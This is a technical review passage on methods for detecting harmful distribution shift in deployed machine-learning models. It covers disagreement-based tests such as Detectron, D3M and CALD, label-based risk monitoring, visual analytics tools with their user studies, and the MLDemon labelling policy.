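The tests used samples of 10, 20 and 50 cases, far fewer than most of the experiments in *Failing Loudly*. They covered three shifts known to lower accuracy. The heart disease records come from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is a later set of photographs, collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* compares Detectron with six older methods and its own method, D3M. Each table cell gives the share of runs that raised an alarm for samples of 10, 20 and 50.

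| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 13 / 22 / 46% | 7 / 5 / 12% | 16 / 38 / 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 11 / 36 / 66% | 5 / 3 / 4% | 16 / 40 / 89% |
| Deep ensemble | 13 / 32 / 64% | 33 / 52 / 68% | 14 / 26 / 82% |
| Domain classifier | 15 / 51 / 98% | 3 / 4 / 4% | 11 / 59 / 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9 / 12 / 27% | 24 / 10 / 5% | 42 / 62 / 69% |
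| H-divergence | 15 / 26 / 37% | 2 / 5 / 4% | 3 / 7 / 23% |
| Detectron | 24 / 57 / 82% | 37 / 54 / 83% | 97 / 100 / 96% |
| D3M | 38 / 25 / 69% | 40 / 45 / 74% | 89 / 93 / 99% |

The relative Mahalanobis method measures how far a case lies from the training data in the model's feature space. A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. H-divergence compares how well a model can fit each sample separately with how well it can fit the two combined.

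Detectron's advantage is clearest on Camelyon17, where it nearly always detects the shift from ten images. On CIFAR-10.1, most methods that compare distributions do no better than raising alarms at random, even with 50 photographs. The new photographs look much like the old ones, yet the classifier makes more mistakes on them. The domain classifier does best on the heart disease data with 50 patients, perhaps because the hospitals' records are easy to tell apart.

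All three shifts are harmful, though, so the table shows only how often each method detects a harmful shift. A test that raised an alarm at every shift, harmful or not, would get a perfect score. Showing that a method responds specifically to harm would also require testing it on harmless shifts.

### When disagreement means harm

The reasoning is sound in one direction. If the model now makes more mistakes, a thorough enough search would find a rival, provided the correct labelling rule has not changed and the new classifiers are flexible enough to express it. This is because the correct rule fits the source data and disagrees with the model more often on the new data. So if no rival exists, the model is no worse than before.

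In practice, the absence of an alarm is a weaker assurance. Detectron and D3M compare the largest disagreement found in each sample, and the theory in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* implies that this comparison can miss a rise in errors of up to twice the model's source error rate. If a model is wrong 5% of the time on source data, a rise of ten percentage points could go undetected even with unlimited data and a perfect search.

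Conversely, the model can be right even when a rival exists. If the self-employed applicants repay just as the salaried ones do, the model is right about them and all 13 of the rival's reversed predictions are wrong. The alarm then means only that the source data give no grounds for confidence.

The D3M paper offers a lemma meant to close this gap. It assumes that the labelling rule stays the same and that the shift changes the probability of any set of cases by at most κ. Under these assumptions, disagreement implies harm if it rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's source error. But the cases on which two fixed classifiers disagree are one such set, so their probability can rise by at most κ, and the lemma as written applies to no real shift. If κ is ten percentage points, for example, disagreement would have to rise by more than 20 points but can rise by at most ten.

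If the classifiers are very flexible, Detectron can find a rival after almost any shift, which brings back the false alarms it was meant to avoid. If they are too simple, it can miss serious harm. Suppose salaried applicants default if they earn less than $30,000 and self-employed ones if they earn less than $60,000. The lender has trained only on salaried applicants, and its model and the rivals can use only an income cut-off. Every cut-off that fits the source data is about $30,000, so the rivals can't disagree with the model about anyone who earns $50,000. If all the new applicants are self-employed and 40% earn between $30,000 and $60,000, the error rate rises from zero to 40% and Detectron raises no alarm. This is a true covariate shift, because the rule has not changed. If the rule changes while the inputs stay the same, no test can detect the change without labels, as the flipped loan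 outcomes showed.

### Newer tests without labels

Detectron needs the source data and new training for every batch it checks. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records next to a deployed model indefinitely, and training during live use is slow. D3M (2025), which Krishnan also co-wrote, avoids both problems. While training the model, it fits a probability distribution over the outputs of the final layer. To check a batch, it draws many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution and records the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if that share is unusually high compared with batches of source data.

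However, D3M's results vary widely between runs. On heart disease data with 20 patients, it detected 25% of the shifts on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. It also draws its alternative classifiers at random and never checks them against the source data, so some may simply be bad.

Unlike the table above, the D3M study includes a harmless shift. Its model predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. When the researchers trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years, its performance barely changed and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients of other ages, performance fell clearly, and D3M and every other method detected the shift.

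In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran a broader test, comparing 15 existing monitors with CALD, their monitor for pretrained table models, on seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. CALD briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict its original predictions on 128 new cases while staying right on a small labelled set of source cases, called the anchor. If the new cases resemble the source data, the two goals conflict and the model does badly on the anchor. If they differ, the model can meet both goals, so an unusually good result on the anchor triggers the alarm. With 50 calibration runs and a nominal level of 5%, the false alarm rate when nothing has shifted is guaranteed to be no more than about 7%.

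Most existing monitors turned out to measure novelty rather than harm. Averaged over the data sets, a version of MMD detected 94% of the harmful shifts but also flagged 83% of the harmless ones. When CALD monitored a model called TabICL, it detected 95% of the harmful shifts and flagged 43% of the harmless ones. With another model, TabPFN, it detected 77% and flagged 53%.

Those averages make CALD look somewhat better than it is. A monitor that tracks only the model's highest predicted probability also detected 95% of the harmful shifts, and it raised no alarm on 45% of the harmless ones. CALD's advantage on harmless shifts comes entirely from one set of US census records, on which accuracy rose by 9.4 points. CALD never raised an alarm there, while the simpler monitor always did. On the other six harmless shifts, the simpler monitor avoided false alarms slightly more often, 52% of the time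 against 50% for CALD. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned CALD's learning rate on each data set using known shifted data, which an operator would not have, although they report similar average detection with one fixed rate.

CALD still has trouble telling large harmless shifts from harmful ones. On hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, it raised an alarm at least 92% of the time even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. In an artificial example, it ignored a small harmless shift in the inputs but raised alarms for larger harmless ones. Its mathematical guarantee of detection covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten data sets where the researchers checked it.

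Solozobov describes another approach, a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that estimates errors directly. It trains a second model to predict the first model's errors and tracks those predictions over time. Because the second model learns from past errors, it too may be unreliable on kinds of applicants that were absent from its training data.

### A null hypothesis of "no worse"

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) introduces D-SOS, which changes the null hypothesis instead of training rival models. It replaces the usual hypothesis of equal distributions with the hypothesis that the new sample is not substantively worse than the old one. Noninferiority trials in medicine use a similar idea to test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an established one.

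D-SOS uses an outlier score chosen by the user, such as the model's uncertainty about a case, where higher means worse. For each threshold, it compares the shares of old and new cases that score above it. It gives more weight to high thresholds, so changes among ordinary cases have little effect. It raises an alarm only if the new sample has too many high scores.

Kamulete illustrates this in *A 10-minute Crash Course* with measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. In a random split into 100 training and 50 test flowers, a domain classifier score gave a p-value of about 0.004 even though there was no real shift. Scores based on prediction errors, uncertainty and data density gave no cause for alarm. A second split put flowers from the densest regions of the data into the test set. The density score showed no problem, but the error and uncertainty scores were high because two of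 the species overlap in those regions.

The meaning of a D-SOS alarm therefore depends on the score used. With a domain classifier's score, "worse" means only "more like the new data", so D-SOS is again close to a test for any shift. Prediction error measures harm directly but requires labels. The model's uncertainty can be computed without labels, but it can miss harm when the model is confident and wrong.

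### Following the error rate with labels

Where labels do arrive, a monitor can test for harm itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use the null hypothesis

R_T ≤ R_S + ε

Here R_S and R_T are the model's risk (its average loss) on source and target data, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. This test assumes nothing about the kind of shift and can detect a change in the labels alone.

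Neither error rate is known exactly, so the monitor computes an upper bound for the source and a lower bound for the target. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on R_T > upper bound on R_S + ε

In one simulation, 1,000 labelled source cases put the upper bound on the error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the observed rate. If a lender's model erred on 10% of its source cases, the same margin plus a tolerance of five points would set the alarm threshold at 17.5%. The lower bound on the new error rate must exceed that threshold to trigger the alarm, so an observed rate of 18% in a small batch isn't enough.

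The lower bound rises or falls as each label arrives. The operator can check it at any time because Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, while an ordinary confidence bound holds only for a single planned look at the data. With a level of 0.05, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whereas the daily test described earlier produces about 18 false alarms a year.

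They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50 and tested whether its error rate had risen by ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit sideways or up and down did consistent harm, though an operator judging by eye would probably have ranked it the least serious.

If the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, and a late failure may raise that average too little to trigger an alarm. After 900 cases with 5% errors and 100 with 50%, the average is only 9.5%. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms, but the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the level of each test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops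 another detector for the same problem and shows that its expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

All this requires labels, which a lender may not have for a year or more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer of them. A second model supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled cases, and the few true labels are used to correct its bias. For example, if the synthetic labels put the lender's error rate at 12%, but understate it by three percentage points on the applicants with known outcomes, the corrected estimate is 15%. The limit on false alarms holds even if the synthetic labels are poor, though an alarm may then take longer.

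### After a harm alarm

A Detectron alarm gives a lender a better reason to act than a Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarm does. But it does not identify which column changed, and it is the same whether self-employed people have begun to apply or a software update has put monthly income in the yearly field. The list of contradicted applicants could give someone a place to start, as it would in the example, where 13 of the 15 are self-employed. However, the model is not necessarily wrong about the applicants on the list, and someone still has to notice what they have in common.

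Some recent methods use labels to help explain the harm. Solozobov describes one by Prinster and colleagues (2025) that adapts to mild covariate shifts and, after detecting a harmful shift, classifies it as a concept shift or an extreme covariate shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for the subgroups whose performance fell and tests which sets of features explain the fall.

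A shift in a feature does not necessarily explain a drop in performance. The same paper gives an example with two features in which the model's loss depends only on the first, but only the second shifts. Performance does not change, yet a test that only checks for shifts in the inputs would flag the second feature. If the lender's applicants start asking for larger loans and its model also starts to fail, the loan size may have nothing to do with the failure.

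## Visual comparison: DataShiftExplorer and a study with 60 users

A lender who needs to find out which column changed will usually start by drawing a chart. But fifty charts are hard to read, and a chart of one column cannot show a change in how two columns are related. *DataShiftExplorer* (Schneider, Keim and El-Assady, 2020) presents a program that draws all the columns in one picture. Zhu and colleagues count it among the binary approaches, but the user has to decide whether the data has shifted.

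Schneider and colleagues did not test how well users can judge a shift from the picture. A group at Oregon State University tested a different display by asking 60 people to work out what had changed in a collection of face photographs.

### A picture of all the features

Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Visual Integration of Model and Data Spaces in Classification Problems* (2023), describes the program in detail. The program compares the training data with one batch of new data and needs neither labels nor the model. The user first sees a bar for each feature, or column of the table. The bar's length is the feature's Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, and sorting by it groups the features that changed most. Beside each bar is a small density plot, a smoothed histogram, with the new data drawn over the training data. The plots help because features with equal statistics can have changed in different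 ways. For example, all the values of one feature may have moved down a little, while another may have gained a second peak.

The main panel has a row of dots for each feature. The program divides the feature's range into equal bins (20 in Schneider's example) and counts the cases in each bin. It adjusts for the different sizes of the two data sets, then subtracts the training count from the new count. A blue dot means that values in that bin have become more common, and a red dot means they have become rarer. White means no difference, and larger dots mean larger differences.

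Suppose the lender compares 1,000 applicants from the training data with 200 new ones and uses only five bins for income.

| Yearly income | Training data | New data | Training share | New share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–20,000 | 100 | 50 | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| $20,000–40,000 | 300 | 70 | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| $40,000–60,000 | 400 | 50 | 40% | 25% | −15 |
| $60,000–80,000 | 150 | 20 | 15% | 10% | −5 |
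| $80,000–100,000 | 50 | 10 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The income row would have, from left to right, a large blue dot, a small blue one, a large red one, a small red one and a white one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is at least 0.20, because 40% of the old applicants and 60% of the new ones earn less than $40,000. The statistic has no sign, so it does not show whether incomes have risen or fallen. The dots show that the lowest incomes have become more common and the middle ones less common, and that the share of the best-paid applicants has not changed.

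Users can compare colours within a row but not between rows, because each feature has its own colour scale. The scale runs from −m to +m, where m is the largest bin count for that feature in either data set. Here m is 40%, so a difference of 15 points gets a little over a third of the full colour. In a feature whose fullest bin held only 20% of the cases, the same difference would look twice as strong. Schneider scaled each feature separately so that one feature with extreme changes would not make changes in the others almost invisible.

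The bins also hide changes within them. If a thousand applicants' incomes fell from $39,000 to $21,000, the table above would not change. With 20 bins of $5,000 each, the fall would be obvious. Schneider notes that the number of bins may significantly affect the picture and that the prototype does not let the user change that number.

### Lines that join the features

The dots show each feature separately, and a second layer of lines shows how the features combine. The program replaces each value in a record with its bin number and draws the record as a line through all the rows. Records with the same bin number in every row share one line, which is thicker the more records it represents. Training records are salmon and new records are blue. If nothing has changed, the lines of both colours follow similar paths. After a shift, they cross and run in different directions.

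This can reveal a change that separate tests on each feature cannot. Suppose half the applicants in the training data have low incomes and ask for small loans, while the other half have high incomes and ask for large ones. In the new data, the low earners ask for the large loans and the high earners for the small ones. The distributions of income and loan size are the same as before, so both statistics are zero and every dot is white. But the salmon lines for the training data run from low to low and from high to high, while the blue lines for the new data cross between them. However, sorting by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would put both features at the bottom, where a user looking for changes is least likely to look.

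Too many lines make the picture unreadable, so the user can hide those that represent fewer than a chosen number of records. Clicking on a dot shows only the records with a value in that bin. The lender could click on the large blue dot for incomes under $20,000 and follow the blue lines to see what size of loan these new applicants want, which helps identify the cases the shift affects.

The filter depends on records sharing a line, which two applicants do only if they fall into the same bin on all eight features. With 20 bins per feature, there are 25.6 billion possible combinations. The filter works if the data form a few tight clusters. In a more scattered data set, most lines could represent one record each, and the filter would remove nearly everything.

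Schneider generated artificial data for all the examples, to have full control over the changes, and names the lack of user studies as the main limitation. The thesis, which appeared three years after the original paper, still lists studies with users and with real data as future work. Schneider also says that the display works only up to a certain number of features. So there is a clear account of what a person could read from DataShiftExplorer, but no evidence of how many people read it correctly.

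### Two shifts with similar scores

None of these displays takes the model into account, so they cannot show whether a change does harm. Schneider's thesis addresses this problem in two further experiments inspired by Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have almost identical summary statistics but look very different when plotted. Schneider wanted to know whether two shifts with similar change scores could have opposite effects on a model, and whether a picture could reveal the difference before the labels arrive.

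The first experiment used artificial data with eight features and two, three or four classes (the possible labels). Half of the new cases came from the same distribution as the training data. In the other half, Schneider moved four of the eight features by a fixed amount and varied which classes these cases belonged to, covering all 25 possible combinations. The model was a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Schneider used principal component analysis to reduce the eight features to two and plotted the old and new cases together.

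Two patterns dominated. In some runs, a class spread into a neighbouring region with no training data, and the model performed as well as before. In others, a class crossed the model's learned boundary into another class's region, and performance fell significantly.

A short extension changed only the class proportions. With two classes, the shares went from 30% and 70% to 70% and 30%, and performance dropped a good deal. With three classes, the shares went from 20%, 20% and 60% to 20%, 60% and 20%, and performance dropped moderately. In Schneider's plots, the drop was larger where the growing class overlapped more with its neighbours.

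In the second experiment, Schneider trained a simple neural network on 2,000 cases with eight features and three classes, and it reached an accuracy of 0.97 on 1,000 further cases. Schneider then created two sets of 1,000 new cases, both with shifted features and changed class proportions. The method for creating the two sets differed only in which class was more common.

| | Features with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.2 or more | Accuracy on new data |
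|---|---|---|
| Class spreads into empty space | 5 of 8 | 0.96 |
| Class moves over another class | 3 of 8 | about 0.59 |

With samples of this size, a statistic of 0.2 has a p-value of around 10⁻²³, so a test would raise an alarm in both cases. An operator who judged by the number of changed features would worry more about the harmless case. *Failing Loudly* also contained a harmless shift, in the turntable photographs, but Schneider's pair is more instructive because the same generator and the same kind of model produced both outcomes.

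*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) gives the same explanation for harmless shifts. New data that lie far from the model's decision boundary, on the correct side, do not make the model less accurate. The paper's method measures the model's risk directly and attributes changes in that risk to particular features.

### Seeing the movement without labels

Schneider added three layers to the scatter plot to show the direction of movement. The first draws contours around each class in the training data. The second colours each new case by a density difference, which the program calculates by counting the training cases and the new cases within a fixed radius of it. A large surplus of new cases means that this part of the plot has become denser. The third draws the path of each class's centroid, its average position, from the training data to the combined training and new data.

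Computing the centroids for the new data would require labels, which are not available yet. The program therefore assigns each new case to the class whose training centroid is closest. This works for a class that spreads into empty space on its own side, since its new cases are still closest to their own centroid. It works badly for the harmful pattern, for example when defaulters used to have low incomes and people with high incomes now default as well. Their points land among those of the people who repay, so the program counts them as repaying customers. The picture then looks the same as if the lender had attracted more customers who repay.

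Schneider's harmful cases involve this problem at least in part. The thesis describes the moved features as a covariate shift, but when one class moves into another's region, the same inputs get a different label, which is also a concept shift. In the first experiment's plots, the new points are coloured by class, so a viewer can see one class move over another. An operator without labels would see only points of a single colour. The density layer is probably more useful in practice, because it does not depend on guessed labels and can show cases concentrating near a boundary, where classifiers make most of their mistakes.

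Schneider writes that, without visualisation, scores of distribution change alone could not have separated the harmless shifts from the harmful ones. That is fair for scores that look at one feature at a time and ignore the model. But the thesis does not compare the plots with measures that take the model into account, such as the share of new cases close to its decision boundary. Also, no one other than the author had to interpret the plots.

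Schneider acknowledges the restriction to linearly separable data, in which straight lines or flat planes can divide the classes. Principal component analysis keeps such classes apart reasonably well when it reduces eight features to two. If the classes wind around each other, their points may overlap in the plot and no movement would be visible. Even with separable classes, a shift that spreads a class equally in all directions barely moves its centroid. Other projection methods, such as the popular t-SNE, separate tangled classes better. But distances between far-apart groups in a t-SNE plot mean little and each run gives a different layout, so a user could not trust it to show which way a class had moved.

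### Comparing photographs side by side

Users can understand a shift in a named table column such as "income", but not a shift in the values of a single pixel in a photograph. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, therefore had people compare the images themselves. Their software picks out small groups of images in which a shift is likely and shows old and new images side by side.

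To find these groups, it gives every image a score based on a density ratio, the frequency of that kind of image in the source data divided by its frequency in the target data:

r(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

If faces with sunglasses make up 1% of the source images and 4% of the target images, r is 0.25 for such a face. The display uses the inverse and calls it a "suspicion score", which here would be 4. A neural network learns the ratio by minimising

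average of r(x) over target images − average of ln r(x) over source images

The first term pushes the ratio down on images common in the target data, and the second pushes it up on images common in the source data. For the sunglasses, the network minimises 0.04 r − 0.01 ln r, which is smallest at r = 0.25. The score ranks images much as a domain classifier's output does, since both depend on how much more common an image is in one data set than in the other.

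Olson and colleagues chose this score after 80 trials on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes, such as glasses or a hat. In each trial they restricted one attribute in the training images, left the test images as they were, and checked whether a method ranked the new kind of image above the rest. The best combination scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It passed each photograph through a network trained on ImageNet and estimated the density ratio from that network's features. The same ratio method on raw pixels scored 0.57. A standard outlier detector on the ImageNet features scored 0.54, perhaps because it detects faces that are unusual in general, and a smiling face is not.

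The researchers call the display a side-by-side histogram. It sorts a group of similar images into five rows by suspicion score, with source images on the left and target images on the right. The rows are made of thumbnails instead of bars. In one example, the right side has more images in the top rows, and only the right side includes faces with smiles, glasses and neckties. The user has to notice and describe these differences.

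### Five planted changes

Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people through university mailing lists and gave each a $10 gift card. Their average age was 24. Seven had never taken a computer science class, and 11 had taken at least one in artificial intelligence. The study took place online. Participants watched a video tutorial that used pictures of flowers and answered questions to check that they had understood it.

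Each participant had two tasks, each with 5,000 source photographs and 10,000 target photographs. In each task, 1,000 of the target photographs introduced new features, which were glasses, smiles and neckties in one task and hats and facial hair in the other. Participants spent 10 to 20 minutes on each task, then listed up to five differences they believed they had found.

The study compared two ways of working with the display. In the first, a participant picked a photograph from a list sorted by suspicion score and saw the source and target images most similar to it. In the second, the software grouped the target images into 100 clusters and presented the ten with the highest average score. The participant picked a cluster and saw up to 50 of its images beside an equal number of source images, with no single photograph as a reference point. Each participant used the first method for one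 task and the second for the other.

The study also compared two representations for judging which images were similar. Half the participants worked with ImageNet features and half with features learned by the density ratio network. The suspicion scores were the same for everyone, so any difference between the two halves comes from how the software grouped the images. A network trained on ImageNet groups faces by features that help it recognise objects. The density ratio network learned features that separate source from target images, so it should tend to group faces that share a newly introduced attribute.

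This gives four combinations, with 15 participants for each combination and task. The table shows how many of them found each change.

| Way of working and representation | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | Hats | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single photograph, ImageNet | 4 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Cluster, ImageNet | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Single photograph, density ratio | 7 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
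| Cluster, density ratio | 11 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| All participants (of 60) | 26 | 33 | 9 | 58 | 15 |

People did best overall when they started from a single photograph and used the density ratio features. With this combination, 13 of 15 people found the smiles, about twice as many as with any other. But only four found the neckties and six found the facial hair. Of the 15 people who used this combination to look for glasses, smiles and neckties, 14 found at least one of the three and only two found them all.

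The type of change mattered at least as much as the display. Nearly everyone found the hats whichever version they used, while 51 of the 60 missed the neckties. A hat changes the outline of the whole head, whereas a necktie takes up only a few pixels at the bottom of a portrait. People may also see a necktie without thinking it worth mentioning.

### Missed changes and false reports

Participants also reported changes that the researchers had not planted. The next table gives precision, the share of a participant's answers that named a planted change, and recall, the share of planted changes that the participant found. Olson and colleagues call the last measure in the table a false positive rate, but it goes above 1, so it must be the average number of false reports per person.

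| Way of working and representation | Task | Precision | Recall | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single photograph, ImageNet | Glasses, smiles, neckties | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.40 |
| Cluster, ImageNet | Glasses, smiles, neckties | 0.35 | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| Single photograph, density ratio | Glasses, smiles, neckties | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Cluster, density ratio | Glasses, smiles, neckties | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.47 |
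| Single photograph, ImageNet | Hats, facial hair | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Cluster, ImageNet | Hats, facial hair | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Single photograph, density ratio | Hats, facial hair | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Cluster, density ratio | Hats, facial hair | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.40 |

Even in the best case, participants missed almost half of the changes to glasses, smiles and neckties, and about half of them reported a change that was not there. With the clusters and the ImageNet features, most of their answers for this task were wrong. A team that relied on such answers to decide what new training data to collect would often collect the wrong kind.

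Some of the reports counted as false may have been correct, however. In ordinary portraits, neckties and beards mostly appear on men, so adding such photographs probably also raised the share of men. A participant who wrote "more men" would then have been correct, even though that change was not on the researchers' list. The paper does not include the answers counted as wrong, so readers cannot tell how often this happened.

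People made fewer false reports in both tasks when they worked from a single photograph rather than a cluster. One participant said that "having a selected image helps to understand the process". With a cluster, a person has to compare dozens of new faces with each other and with the old ones before knowing what to look for. The size of the advantage is less certain. Olson and colleagues write that precision on the first task was at least 0.37 higher with a single photograph, but their figures show this only for the density ratio features. For the ImageNet features, the difference was 0.07.

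For the glasses, by contrast, clusters led to more discoveries than single photographs did, 11 against seven. This was because the software, using the density ratio features, had grouped all the target faces with sunglasses into one cluster, so anyone who opened it saw a whole page of them. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that clusters can work well if they happen to coincide with the change.

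The statistical support for the other comparisons is also weak. Olson and colleagues ran 30 tests, six comparisons for each of the five attributes. Six had p-values below 0.05, the smallest about 0.01, but none met the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0017 for 30 tests. When the two ways of working are combined, the density ratio features did at least as well as the ImageNet features for every attribute, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent. But groups of 15 are too small to show how large the benefit is.

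### The missing comparison with a plain list

Rabanser and colleagues judged their ranked images themselves, whereas Olson and colleagues asked people who did not know what the researchers had changed. Olson's team describes reading a sorted list from top to bottom as the usual method without visualisation. They argue that such a list makes it hard to compare new images with old ones and to find a pattern.

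That is plausible, but the study did not test how much the display helped, because no group worked from a plain list. All 60 participants used the side-by-side histogram, and the experiment varied only what the histogram contained and how participants reached it. If they had scrolled through the 100 most suspicious photographs instead, 13 of 15 people might still have noticed the smiles, or far fewer might have.

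Every data set also contained a change, and every participant knew there was something to find. Olson and colleagues leave tests on data without a shift for future work. People asked to list up to five differences between two piles of photographs will tend to find some, even if there has been no shift. If a monitor raised false alarms, an operator would regularly be looking for a shift that wasn't there, and the false reports in the table suggest that the operator might well find an explanation for it anyway.

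The study was still large by the standards of the field. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey of programs that combine charts with language models, found user studies in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants. It cites two earlier surveys of visualisation research that found medians of 9 and 13. *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports research that found gaps between what visualisation tools for machine learning are meant to do and the evidence that they do it.

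### Displays for analysts at work

Students looking at celebrities have an easier task in one respect, because they already understand features such as hats. Analysts at a company look at hundreds of features computed by other people or programs, and they want to know where a change came from. *Data+Shift* (Palmeiro, Malveiro and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool built for this purpose at Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud.

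Data+Shift first shows a heatmap with one row for each feature and one column for each period, such as a day. For each cell, the program compares the feature's histogram for that period with a reference histogram and calculates how unusual the difference would be in the reference period. Light grey cells are unremarkable, yellow to red cells deserve attention, and black cells indicate an alarm. A sudden change, for example from a technical fault, darkens a row from one day to the next, while a gradual change in customers' behaviour darkens it slowly. The user can then open a histogram of any feature and move a slider through the dates.

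For finding a cause, the most useful part of Data+Shift is its view of related features. Suppose the lender's model uses the ratio of debt to income, and the row for this ratio turns black. Data+Shift would show the rows for debt and income next to it. If the debt row is grey and the income row turned black on the same day as the ratio, the analyst knows to check the income field first and could soon find a faulty software update there. Neither DataShiftExplorer nor a harm alarm offers this view, because neither records which columns are derived from others.

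Palmeiro and colleagues describe the p-value in a cell as "the probability that the feature keeps the same distribution", which is the misreading Wasserstein and Lazar warn against. The colours are still a sensible way to rank the days and features.

The evidence that Data+Shift helps comes from one data scientist at Feedzai, who had also advised on the design. In a 45-minute session, he explored data from an online shop while thinking aloud. He soon noticed five features that had raised alarms from the first day and suspected a problem with data quality. He estimated that the work he had done in 20 minutes could take up to an hour without the tool. He also said that the features still needed a full analysis, including a look at the individual records. Palmeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they did no formal user testing.

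Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) held weekly discussions with four experts for two months before building DriftVis, a tool that monitors streaming data (*Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*). The experts knew of commercial services that raise alarms, but these did not show where in the data the change had occurred. Knowing this would let them label only the new kinds of cases, which is much less work than labelling everything. They also wanted to know the cause. One expert's model for inspecting computer motherboards began to reject good ones because a new batch had a different height. Another expert had traced a drop in performance to a change in a camera's angle, so the right repair was to the camera rather than the model.

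DriftVis measures the size of a shift by the energy distance:

d = (2A − B − C) / 2A

A is the average distance between an old and a new case, and B and C are the average distances within the old data and within the new data. For old cases 0 and 1 and new cases 2 and 3, A is 2, B and C are 0.5 each, and d is 0.75. If the two distributions are identical, d is 0. A line chart shows d over time, and an animated scatter plot shows which regions are filling up with new data. The scatter plot uses a constrained form of t-SNE to keep the picture stable over time. Yang and colleagues demonstrated the system on weather forecasts and on the changing topics of academic papers. Schneider objects that t-SNE does not preserve distances well enough for a user to recognise harmless shifts.

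More recent tools extend the same ideas. *dashi* (2026), a Python library, draws maps in which the colour at each point shows the frequency of a value on a date, and it can draw a separate map for each label. A lender with known outcomes could look at the incomes of defaulters alone over the years. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, agree with Zhu and colleagues that knowing whether a change has occurred is not enough. Some of their explanations use prototypes, which are typical examples, and take the form "Dataset B contains fewer examples that look like this". They support their methods with case studies on tables, heart signals, mammograms and other data.

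*Model-Aware Visual Analytics for Aligning Data Shift in Network Traffic Classification* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for specialists who classify internet traffic. Users can move from an overview of the whole distribution down to individual data packets and see explanations of the model's decisions. In a qualitative evaluation, practitioners used the dashboard to detect shifts, interpret them with their own knowledge of networks and plan corrections. This kind of evaluation can show that experts find a use for each view, but measuring how often they identify a shift correctly requires planted changes and a count of right and wrong answers, as in the Oregon State study.

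## Asking experts for labels: MLDemon

A person looking at charts or sorted photographs has to work out what has changed. In *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), the person only has to supply the correct answer for a few cases. The program determines when to request these answers and uses them to keep a running estimate of the model's accuracy.

MLDemon mainly estimates the model's current accuracy. It can also report whether accuracy is above or below a limit, but that yes-or-no answer is about the model's performance, not the data. Zhu and colleagues therefore misdescribed MLDemon when they listed it among the systems that treat monitoring as a yes-or-no question about shift. The rest of their criticism does apply, because an operator who learns that accuracy has fallen from 86% to 74% still does not know what changed. Ginart and colleagues themselves list the inability to go beyond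 an alert as a limitation.

### The price of a label

Their example is a social media platform where a model decides whether a post should lead to a ban. A human moderator can check the decision, but this takes expensive time. For every new post, the monitoring program decides whether to send it to the moderator and what accuracy to report. Ginart and colleagues judge a policy for making these decisions by its loss:

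L = cQ + R

Q is the share of posts that the moderator labels, and R is the average gap between the reported accuracy and the true one. The operator sets c, the weight of labeling relative to error, which is lower when labels are easier to get. Suppose one policy labels 4% of posts and has an average gap of six percentage points, while another labels 10% and has an average gap of four points. If c is 1, the first policy is better, with a loss of 0.10 against 0.14. If c is 0.1, the second is better, with a loss of 0.050 against 0.064.

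When the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above a limit, R counts an error only if the estimate is on the wrong side of that limit. The further the true accuracy is from the limit, the more the error counts.

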